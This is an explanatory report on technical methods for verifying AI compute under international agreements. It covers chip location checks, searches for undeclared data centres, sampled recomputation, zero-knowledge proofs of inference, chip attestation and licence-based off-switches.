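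Existing law does very little to help governments count AI chips or find undeclared data centres. The European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report their own computing, and as of April 2026 none had an independent technical way to check the figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The revoked US executive order required companies to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. American export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but they do not themselves let officials see whether a buyer has passed the chips on through a third country.

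### Checking location by signal delay

Officials could check from a distance whether a chip is roughly where the register puts it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server times the exchange. A signal can travel only so fast, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

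Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose a company says it has installed a batch of chips in Malaysia. If a server in neighbouring Singapore received a reply from the chips within 5 milliseconds, they would have to be within 500 km. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply would therefore show that the chips had not gone to China.

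A slow reply proves much less, because the signal may have taken an indirect route or waited in busy equipment. A chip in the next building could also take 20 milliseconds to reply. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but it cannot prove that the chip has moved. It also requires a trusted server within a few hundred kilometres of every site.

The limit also depends on how the signal travels. Radio signals move through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, about 50% faster than light in fibre. If an opponent might build a radio link, a verifier has to assume the higher speed, which makes the limit 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond reply.

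Stealing the key would be a more serious attack. Anyone who extracted it from the chip could put it in a small device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart call location tracking relatively straightforward but doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist this kind of tampering. Satellite navigation would not solve the problem, because an operator can feed the receiver false signals. An operator can also unplug a chip. The register would then show that the chip had stopped responding, and inspectors could ask to see it.

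Location checks have so far attracted interest mainly as a way to enforce export controls. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. That December Nvidia said it had developed software that could estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so a government hiding a cluster would leave it off, though a company might find it useful for locating stolen chips.

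### Searching for sites nobody declared

Accounting cannot locate chips that disappeared before anyone kept a register, so verifiers also have to search for undeclared data centres. The large size of AI projects makes this search easier.

Epoch AI has tried to find data centres using public information. It collects candidate sites from news reports, permits and company documents, then checks them against satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the visible features of large data centres: rows of cooling equipment, a line of rectangular diesel generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables leading out of it remain visible.

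Images can also show whether a site is running. At a data centre in Chester, Virginia, coloured smears on the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*. Epoch estimated that the site held 88,000 H100-equivalents and that its computers drew 82 megawatts (MW).

Epoch's catalogue covered sites holding about 15 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It concentrated on the largest and most visible sites, so a government with more analysts could certainly find more. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some smaller sites are too obscure for news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. That search covered the United States, where most owners have no particular reason to hide their sites. Even when Epoch finds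 a site, it may not be able to tell who uses it.

If a utility will share its electricity records, they can help locate undeclared data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, so steady demand doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, averaging about 75 MW each. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often a power-based search would raise a false alarm.

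Building a data centre leaves other traces. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests combining shipping records, building permits, job advertisements and water use. One unusual record may mean nothing, but a warehouse that suddenly needs network engineers, a new substation and a large water supply is worth investigating. Baker and colleagues add another source of information, the suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, who may know about projects that chip makers don't.

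Intercepted communications are of limited help because most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and an operator can cut the site off from the internet altogether. Ground sensors might pick up vibration from cooling machinery, but only near a place that someone already suspects. Operators have less control over the people involved. A large site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk to a foreign intelligence service or come forward as a whistleblower.

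### Why small sites are hard to see

Satellite searches seem to work well above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The main evidence is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which tests how well software can recognise data centres from satellite data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample. It missed all four below that level (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

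Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely. The sample evidently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect detection rate also has to be judged alongside the false alarm rate, since a program that flagged every building would find every data centre. If a country had 200,000 buildings worth checking and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to follow up 2,000 false leads.

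Data centres are recognisable from the air mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites can use the same equipment as ordinary buildings, so they are probably harder to identify. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the time each site would need to reach the lowest proposed limit on training.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
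|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings, rarely small ones | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Shops and offices everywhere | About 10 months |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of those above that size, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. But a cluster of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container cooled by the type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

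Power records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a major government to examine one by one, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. An ordinary business can also draw 0.1 MW continuously, and millions of commercial customers are of a similar size.

As chips become more efficient, a data centre can hold more computing power without being detected by satellite. Satellite detection depends on the heat a site gives off, so a detection limit of 10 MW stays the same when chips improve. If the next generation of chips does twice as much arithmetic with the same power, a site just below the limit could hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

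### What changes when someone is hiding

All these estimates assume that the owner hasn't tried to conceal the site. Given the figures on cooling towers, an obvious way to conceal it is to put the chips in a building where a tower wouldn't look unusual. An owner can also avoid electricity records by generating power on site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make this look normal.

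Some researchers have worried about data centres on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial ones off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Cooling would be easy, and existing undersea power cables can carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required.

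Repairs would be the main difficulty with an underwater data centre. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Engineers on land can walk over and replug a cable, but a state working underwater would need many spare chips and connections, and would probably still fall behind schedule.

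An underwater data centre could be very hard to find once it was running. Currents would disperse its heat before it reached the surface. A listening device might detect the hum of its transformers, but the device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, probably inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency. The best time to look is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site would need. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build the hulls.

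Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking factory. Lorries can deliver the chips to a factory with other goods, and nobody will wonder why workers arrive every morning. For the sea, they suggest that states let each other place listening devices where a site might be. They think a refusal would look suspicious, but Iraq showed that a state may refuse inspectors for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A navy that operates submarines, for example, would not want the devices to detect them.

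A data centre finished before the agreement began is even harder to find, because nobody was watching for it as it was built. Governments keep old satellite images that would show its construction, but analysts first have to know where to look.

### Which part of the job fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a computing limit into three problems: preventing escape (keeping monitored chips from doing banned work), preventing uncontrolled acquisition (ensuring that every new chip goes into a monitored facility), and detecting hidden capacity (finding existing chips outside the system). They then examine how each problem gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, forcing governments to lower the limit.

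They expect controls on monitored chips to still work under a lower limit, because inspectors supervise each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. Controls on new chips should also still work, as long as only a few companies make them. But each time the limit is lowered, verifiers have to search for smaller buildings, which are more numerous and harder to distinguish from their surroundings. They conclude that detecting hidden capacity will become intractable before the other two. Most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents should be detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If someone does, they say, verifiers cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

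Whether an agreement can rely on finding hidden data centres depends on where it sets its compute limit. A hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives intelligence agencies some time to find it. The same site would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. No search could be quick enough to stop that, so an agreement with the lower limit would have to rely on keeping chips out of hidden sites.

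Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study by Clymer, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule it out at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reveal. The effect of concealment is highly uncertain. They also considered only specialised AI chips, leaving open whether someone could break an agreement by using consumer graphics chips.

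Koopmanschap and Barten seem a little overconfident about new chips, since the Malaysian trade figures suggest that smugglers have already moved billions of dollars' worth of chips past existing controls. They acknowledge that theft in transit matters more as the limit falls, because a thief then needs fewer chips.

They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden sites, since progress may be easier on other problems. If governments could track every new chip, they would have to search only for chips that already existed when tracking began, which is a strong reason to start early. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, a register of only the chips made from now on would cover half of it in nine months and about five-sixths in two years.

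## Checking declared computation by running samples again

A register can show where a chip is, but inspectors also need to know what it computed. With recomputation, they repeat a random sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. Repeating all of the work would take about as much computing as the original and would expose the prover's models.

The prover has to fix its record of the work before it learns which parts the verifier will repeat. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes data without revealing it. The prover combines each piece of the record with a secret random number, computes a hash of the result and gives the verifier the hash. If the verifier later asks for that piece, the prover must produce data with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data that would match. The random number stops the verifier from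 testing guesses about the record against the hash.

### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this idea to large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to its settings and, where possible, its data. It generates the model's starting weights from a short agreed seed, so that it cannot pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start.
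2. At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the developer cannot alter it, and the developer keeps the copy.
3. The developer also keeps a training record, consisting of the settings, the data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.
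4. The verifier picks chips at random, inspects them for tampering and reads their hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer identifies the training run it came from and commits to that run's record.
6. The developer loads the record into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training between a few pairs of saved copies. Each repeat should end very close to the next saved copy.
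7. The cluster checks whether the run broke a rule, for example by adding up its FLOP, and reports only the answer.

The snapshots connect the developer's declared record of training to the physical chip. A set of weights has so many possible values that a developer could hardly produce the one in the snapshot without running the training that led to it. The snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just beforehand.

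Inspectors would need to visit only a sample of chips. Suppose an owner of 100,000 H100s uses some of them to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month. At full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, nearly 4 percent of the total. Each of those chips has a 95 percent chance of having logged at least one snapshot during the month, so there is about a 3.6 percent chance that a chip chosen at random from the full 100,000 has a snapshot from the run. By Shavit's formula, 63 inspections a month would then detect the run with 90 percent probability, or about 770 inspections a year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 7,600 a year.

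The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show that the run broke it. A verifier can compensate by using half the real limit in its calculations. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

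The hardest part is preventing the developer from forging the record. Researchers had already developed a similar method for proving who trained a model, and others had found ways to fool it. Shavit's version has to resist a stronger opponent, who knows the true record and might spend more computing on the forgery than on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, but suggested verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so a forger could never be sure of passing.

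Requiring a developer to commit to its training data in advance blocks some forgeries, because the developer cannot know which weights the training will produce. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data, so the developer has little to commit to beforehand. This limitation matters more now that companies use reinforcement learning widely. A verifier might be able to treat the model's attempts at each task as inference, check them separately, and then repeat the weight updates.

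Shavit also had no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing something unrelated, such as simulating the climate. Some chips would therefore need an exemption from monitoring, and the scheme could only show that owners had not broken the rules on the chips they let the verifier monitor.

Since 2023 engineers have made more progress on verifying inference than on verifying training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research. Newer designs also rely less on the chip to monitor itself. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps Shavit's commitments, random samples and isolated cluster, but replaces the snapshots with taps on the network cables.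 Governments could add taps to existing data centres without waiting years for new chips.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction f of the segments in a record is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each pick misses with probability 1 − f, so all k picks miss with probability (1 − f)^k. If f is 1 percent and k is 300, the chance of detection is about 95 percent, the same as for an inspector looking for missing chips in the register.

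For 95 percent confidence, the verifier needs roughly 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of the record that is false. That means 30 checks if a tenth of the record is false and 3,000 if a thousandth is. The length of the record hardly matters. Three hundred checks work as well on ten million segments as on ten thousand, so sampling takes relatively little work at large sites.

In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run with about 3 percent of its output over 90 days. If the operator recorded the run as inference, about 100 checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. At a site ten times as large, the same run would be 0.3 percent of the output, and the same chance of detection would require about 1,000 checks.

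The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict which segments the verifier will choose and that all segments are the same size. Suppose a prover divides its record into 10,000 segments and puts all the hidden training into one. That segment might represent 3 percent of the computation, but 300 random picks would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. The verifier should therefore weight its choices by chip-hours, so that segments with more computation are more likely to be picked.

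Another assumption is that a false segment always fails the verifier's check. If the test detects only half of false segments, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding a violation that affects 1 percent of segments, instead of 95 percent. Honest segments must also pass. If each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing, 300 checks at an honest site will produce an average of about three false alarms, with only a 5 percent chance of none. To keep the risk of any false alarm across those checks below 5 percent, the verifier needs a test that wrongly fails fewer than one honest segment in about 5,800.

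### Why honest results differ

That standard is harder to meet because AI chips don't always give exactly the same answer when they repeat a computation. They round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

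The order of the calculations depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one model the same input 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. Special software can remove most of this variation when the model and the chip stay the same, but data centres use several types of chip and often change their software.

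Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") to distinguish this noise from a changed model. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number so that answers vary:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

To choose each token, the software adds a random number to every possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the answers are. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a verifier with the model, the question and the seed can predict nearly every token. In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched the prediction exactly.

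When a token doesn't match, DiFR measures how far off it was by subtracting the reported token's total from the highest total. For example, the verifier might calculate 12.31 for "river" and 12.30 for "stream". If the operator reported "stream", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, though it could hardly explain a gap of 3. DiFR limits the effect of extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

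The test used three models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. For each model, Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations: one reference version, four honest versions on different chips or software, and four with a deliberate change. They used half the tokens to calibrate the detector and the other half to test it. The table shows roughly how many tokens the detector needed to tell changed versions from honest ones almost perfectly at false-alarm rates of up to 1 percent.

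| Deliberate change | 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model, mixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | A few thousand |
| Less precise storage of the text so far | 1,000 to 5,000 | Reliable detection |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | No reliable detection |

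The detector could find the temperature change in the largest model when the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, or when rare, large gaps counted for more. Karvonen and colleagues left one honest version of the largest model out of the main results because its noise was about as large as the effect of one of the deliberate changes. What counts as noise is therefore partly a choice, which negotiators would have to make before inspections began.

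These are small changes to a model, mostly ones a company might make to save money. A treaty verifier would more often be looking for an entirely different model, which should be easier to spot, but a government would also try harder to escape detection. The main tests included only one deliberate evasion, a simple one. The operator adjusted the temperature of a cheaper model to make its average statistics look right, which defeated a cruder test but not DiFR.

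The published error rates are also too high for a treaty. Half a million test tokens per configuration make only 100 separate batches of 5,000, far too few to show whether an honest batch fails once in 5,800 times. The honest versions all ran on Nvidia chips. If China insisted on rerunning an American company's work on Huawei chips, the noise might be greater, and someone would have to measure it first.

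A stricter version of DiFR has the operator save a compressed sample of the numbers inside the model as it runs. This can detect the use of 4-bit weights from two tokens, and the two sides don't need to share a seed. However, it shows only that the text and the internal numbers are consistent, so an operator could write any text, then run the declared model over it and save the resulting numbers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions where the stakes are highest.

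### Showing that chips served the declared model

DiFR can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. To support a claim such as "These chips ran only inference in March", the verifier also has to connect the answers to the chips. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, this would take five steps:

1. Network taps on the servers' cables hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the traffic itself.
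2. The prover supplies a list describing what each group of hashes contains, such as a customer's question and the model's answer.
3. The verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The prover loads the matching traffic and the declared model into an isolated cluster, which repeats the inference.
5. The cluster releases a result in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match", and the operators wipe its memory.

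A prover that described training as inference would have trouble passing the fourth step, because the declared model would not reproduce the traffic. The hashes also show when and on which machines the work took place, so the verifier can estimate how much of the chips' time the declared work accounts for.

The isolated cluster is necessary because DiFR needs the model's weights, which the most advanced companies keep secret. The verifier can repeat work faster than the operator first did it because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together. This is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one. The draft's target is a total verification cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

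A mismatch may mean that the prover cheated, but it may also come from a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a fault in the checking software. If governments routinely excuse mismatches as faults, a cheating prover can use the same excuse. The draft therefore proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice.

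Amodo is building a pilot of this kind, combining network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Its account of the pilot does not yet include results. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when negative, so its results should be more informative than a demonstration by the designers.

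Companies have their own reasons to develop these checks. Anthropic once had a fault that lowered the quality of its answers for weeks before anyone found it, and customers who reach a model through another company may suspect that they are getting a cheaper version. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether answers from its working systems came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one harmless fault. The international version will need more work because it must also protect a company's weights from outsiders.

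In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

### Work left off the record

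Recomputation can test only work that the prover has recorded. In the sampling formula, f is the false share of the record, so a secret training run omitted from it has no effect on f. The verifier could therefore check every declared answer without detecting the run.

A prover could even try to use the same chips for declared work and undeclared training. Generating an answer one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, which is also why the verifier can repeat the work faster. The prover might use this idle capacity for training while the declared model continues to answer customers correctly.

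Training a large model this way would require the chips to exchange a lot of data, which network taps could record. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes captured traffic as a "ground truth" for later checks. Taps at the edge of the data centre would miss data that passes only between the chips, so finding hidden training also requires taps on the cables inside.

A hidden job also needs memory. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) and the declared work fills 60. The verifier can send the chip 18 GB of random data and later ask for randomly chosen parts of it at short notice. If the chip returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has probably kept the data in memory, leaving only 2 GB for anything else. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed basing verification on such challenges or on proofs that a chip has erased its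 memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* presents this as a way to avoid replacing or altering a data centre's hardware.

Power readings provide less detail. If a cluster draws nearly full power overnight while its record shows few requests, the verifier knows which hours to ask about. Baker's colleague Gabriel Kulp and another researcher, Amir Nuriyev, have begun testing whether power use can distinguish broad types of work without revealing secrets. The readings are too coarse to identify a model, which may make them easier for a suspicious government to accept.

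### Proofs instead of repeated work

A verifier can also check an answer without repeating the computation. Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with the original list multiplied by C. This takes 300 million multiplications, and a false C is extremely unlikely to pass if the prover could not predict the list.

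In this example the verifier has to see all three tables. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover show that a computation is correct without revealing its private contents, such as a model's weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a system it developed with researchers from universities and cryptography companies and described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve produces a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and requires no exchange of messages with the verifier.

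The operator first commits to the model's weights, which takes one H100 about 39 minutes, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). For each answer, the operator then produces a proof that the committed weights generated it. The customer or inspector checks the proof without receiving the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The weights don't fit in the memory of one H100, so the system feeds them through in pieces. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that each proof takes up about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary 24-thread processor checks it in about 17 seconds. It also reports that VerInf, an earlier open-source system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, and that its proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check. VerInf used a much smaller computer, so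 the comparison exaggerates the improvement, which is still clearly very large.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that creating a FlashProve proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. But this overhead has fallen quickly. An older system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than plain inference. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the new system's speed is 110 tokens per second on one H100.

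Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. If a treaty allowed a laboratory to use only one approved model for automated research, the laboratory could prove that its answers came from the approved weights. The evaluators who approved the model would need to have tested weights with the same commitment.

### What each method costs and whom it requires the parties to trust

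The table compares the methods using Karvonen and colleagues' figures for recomputation and the published figures for FlashProve. It leaves out the cost of buying and guarding the isolated cluster.

| | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to check one answer | A fifth to a third of the original | 70 to 95 times the original |
| Extra computing if the verifier checks 1 answer in 1,000 | 0.02 to 0.03 percent | 7 to 9.5 percent |
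| Largest model tested | 30 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Where the weights go | Into an isolated cluster | They stay with the prover |
| What both sides must trust | The cluster, its guards and the allowance for noise | The cryptography and the software |

Proving an answer takes 70 times as much computing as generating it, so no company would prove every answer, but a verifier needs only a sample. If a service gives a million equally long answers a day and commits to all of them, 300 random proofs a day would have a 95 percent chance of detecting violations in 1 percent of answers. The proofs would add only 2 to 3 percent to the service's computing, well below the draft's 10 percent target. Sampled proofs may therefore already require little enough computing to use, though nobody has yet shown that they work across a whole data centre.

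Recomputation still takes hundreds of times less computing per answer than a proof, but the cluster it runs on is a political problem. The prover has to load its most valuable models into a machine that its rival helped to specify, and the verifier has to trust a result from a machine inside its rival's territory. The verifier can check a proof at home on its own computer.

The proof software has to be correct, because a mistake could let a false answer through. Anthropic released the code publicly with mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which make up about 95 percent of the files. According to 杨's report, Claude did most of the work. A Chinese verifier might reasonably hesitate to rely on software written by an American company's AI, but its own engineers can run the checks and examine whether Anthropic has proved the right properties.

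Training is harder to check with either method. At the May workshop, research groups discussed using zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computation a training run had used. If proving training took 70 times as much computation as training, proving all of a 90-day run on 10,000 chips would occupy 700,000 chips for another 90 days. Sampling would greatly reduce that computation, but the prover would still need a training record that is hard to forge, the problem Shavit left open.

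The draft system overview prefers recomputation and keeps proofs as an alternative if they mature. The two methods could also be used together. If recomputation produced a mismatch and the governments disagreed about whether the cluster was faulty, the prover could offer a proof of that one segment, with an allowance for rounding. Because commitments don't expire, a prover that cheats without the cluster detecting it today also has to consider that the verifier may demand proofs of the same records in a few years, when proofs are easier to produce.

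## Security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to them

A verifier can use recomputation and proofs to test a record of a data centre's work, but the record has to come from equipment inside a building that the prover owns. The verifier can take measurements from security features in the AI chips or from separate devices attached to the cables, racks and power supply. Rival governments may not agree on whom to trust to build either kind of equipment.

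### What a chip can report about itself

Advanced AI chips already contain some useful security features, which their makers added mainly for cloud companies that rent the same machines to many customers. One is secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting unless its firmware (its lowest-level software) carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A counter that only moves upwards prevents the owner from returning to an older version of the firmware.

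With attestation, a verifier can confirm from a distance which software a chip has loaded. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to check that a chip in Texas is running an approved program for serving customers:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
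3. The inspectors send the chip a random number.
4. The chip puts the hashes and the random number into a report and signs it with its private key.
5. The inspectors use the chip maker's public key to check the certificate, and the certificate to check the report. They confirm that the random number is the one they sent, so the report must be new, and compare the hashes with those of the approved software.

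Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* describes a downloadable file with the same contents, so customers can themselves check a report against the chip maker's certificates.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded approved software. It does not show what the software then did, or anything about other chips in the building. Whoever controls the chip maker's signing key also decides which chips count as genuine, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, and American inspectors checking Huawei chips would have to trust Huawei.

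Confidential computing keeps a program's data in a protected area that the chip's owner cannot read. Harack and colleagues explain how two rivals could use it. Both sides review a test program, one side loads its secret model, the other loads its secret questions, and both see only the result. This method would suit a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, but Nvidia did not design the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that version also cannot yet cover a job that runs on many chips, as every frontier training run does. Nvidia advertises its later Blackwell chips as supporting confidential computing across large clusters at close to normal speed.

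### Licences that run out

A chip could also stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version of this idea, which is known as offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent connection to the regulator. Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The chip would handle it as follows:

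1. It checks the regulator's signature, its own identity and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
2. It records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero the chip halts until its owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at very roughly 1.7 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about a week. The owner of a disconnected data centre could apply for a new licence by email. Stolen or smuggled chips would stop once their last licences ran out, and regulators could halt every chip by issuing no more licences.

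Clock cycles show how long a chip has been running but not whether it was training a model or serving customers. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose counting FLOP instead, so that a training run above a certain size could not finish without new approval from a central authority. They present this as a pause button for AI development.

How quickly an off-switch works depends on the length of the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down honest users. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If its licences lasted a week, it could finish two such runs after regulators stopped issuing new licences.

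The H100 already has counters that track its arithmetic, but they were made for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them the weakest choice against a determined opponent. The embedded off-switch design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which needs a licence to keep its part of the chip working. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari, who wrote the assessment, suspects that blocks this small leave too little room for protection against physical attacks.

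Licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel's processors, some of which have extra features that customers can pay to unlock later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a similar option for AI chips, in which a chip without a licence would slow down instead of stopping. In one published scheme, the chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

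### A second processor to watch the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device, called a flexHEG. A tamper-protected enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it.

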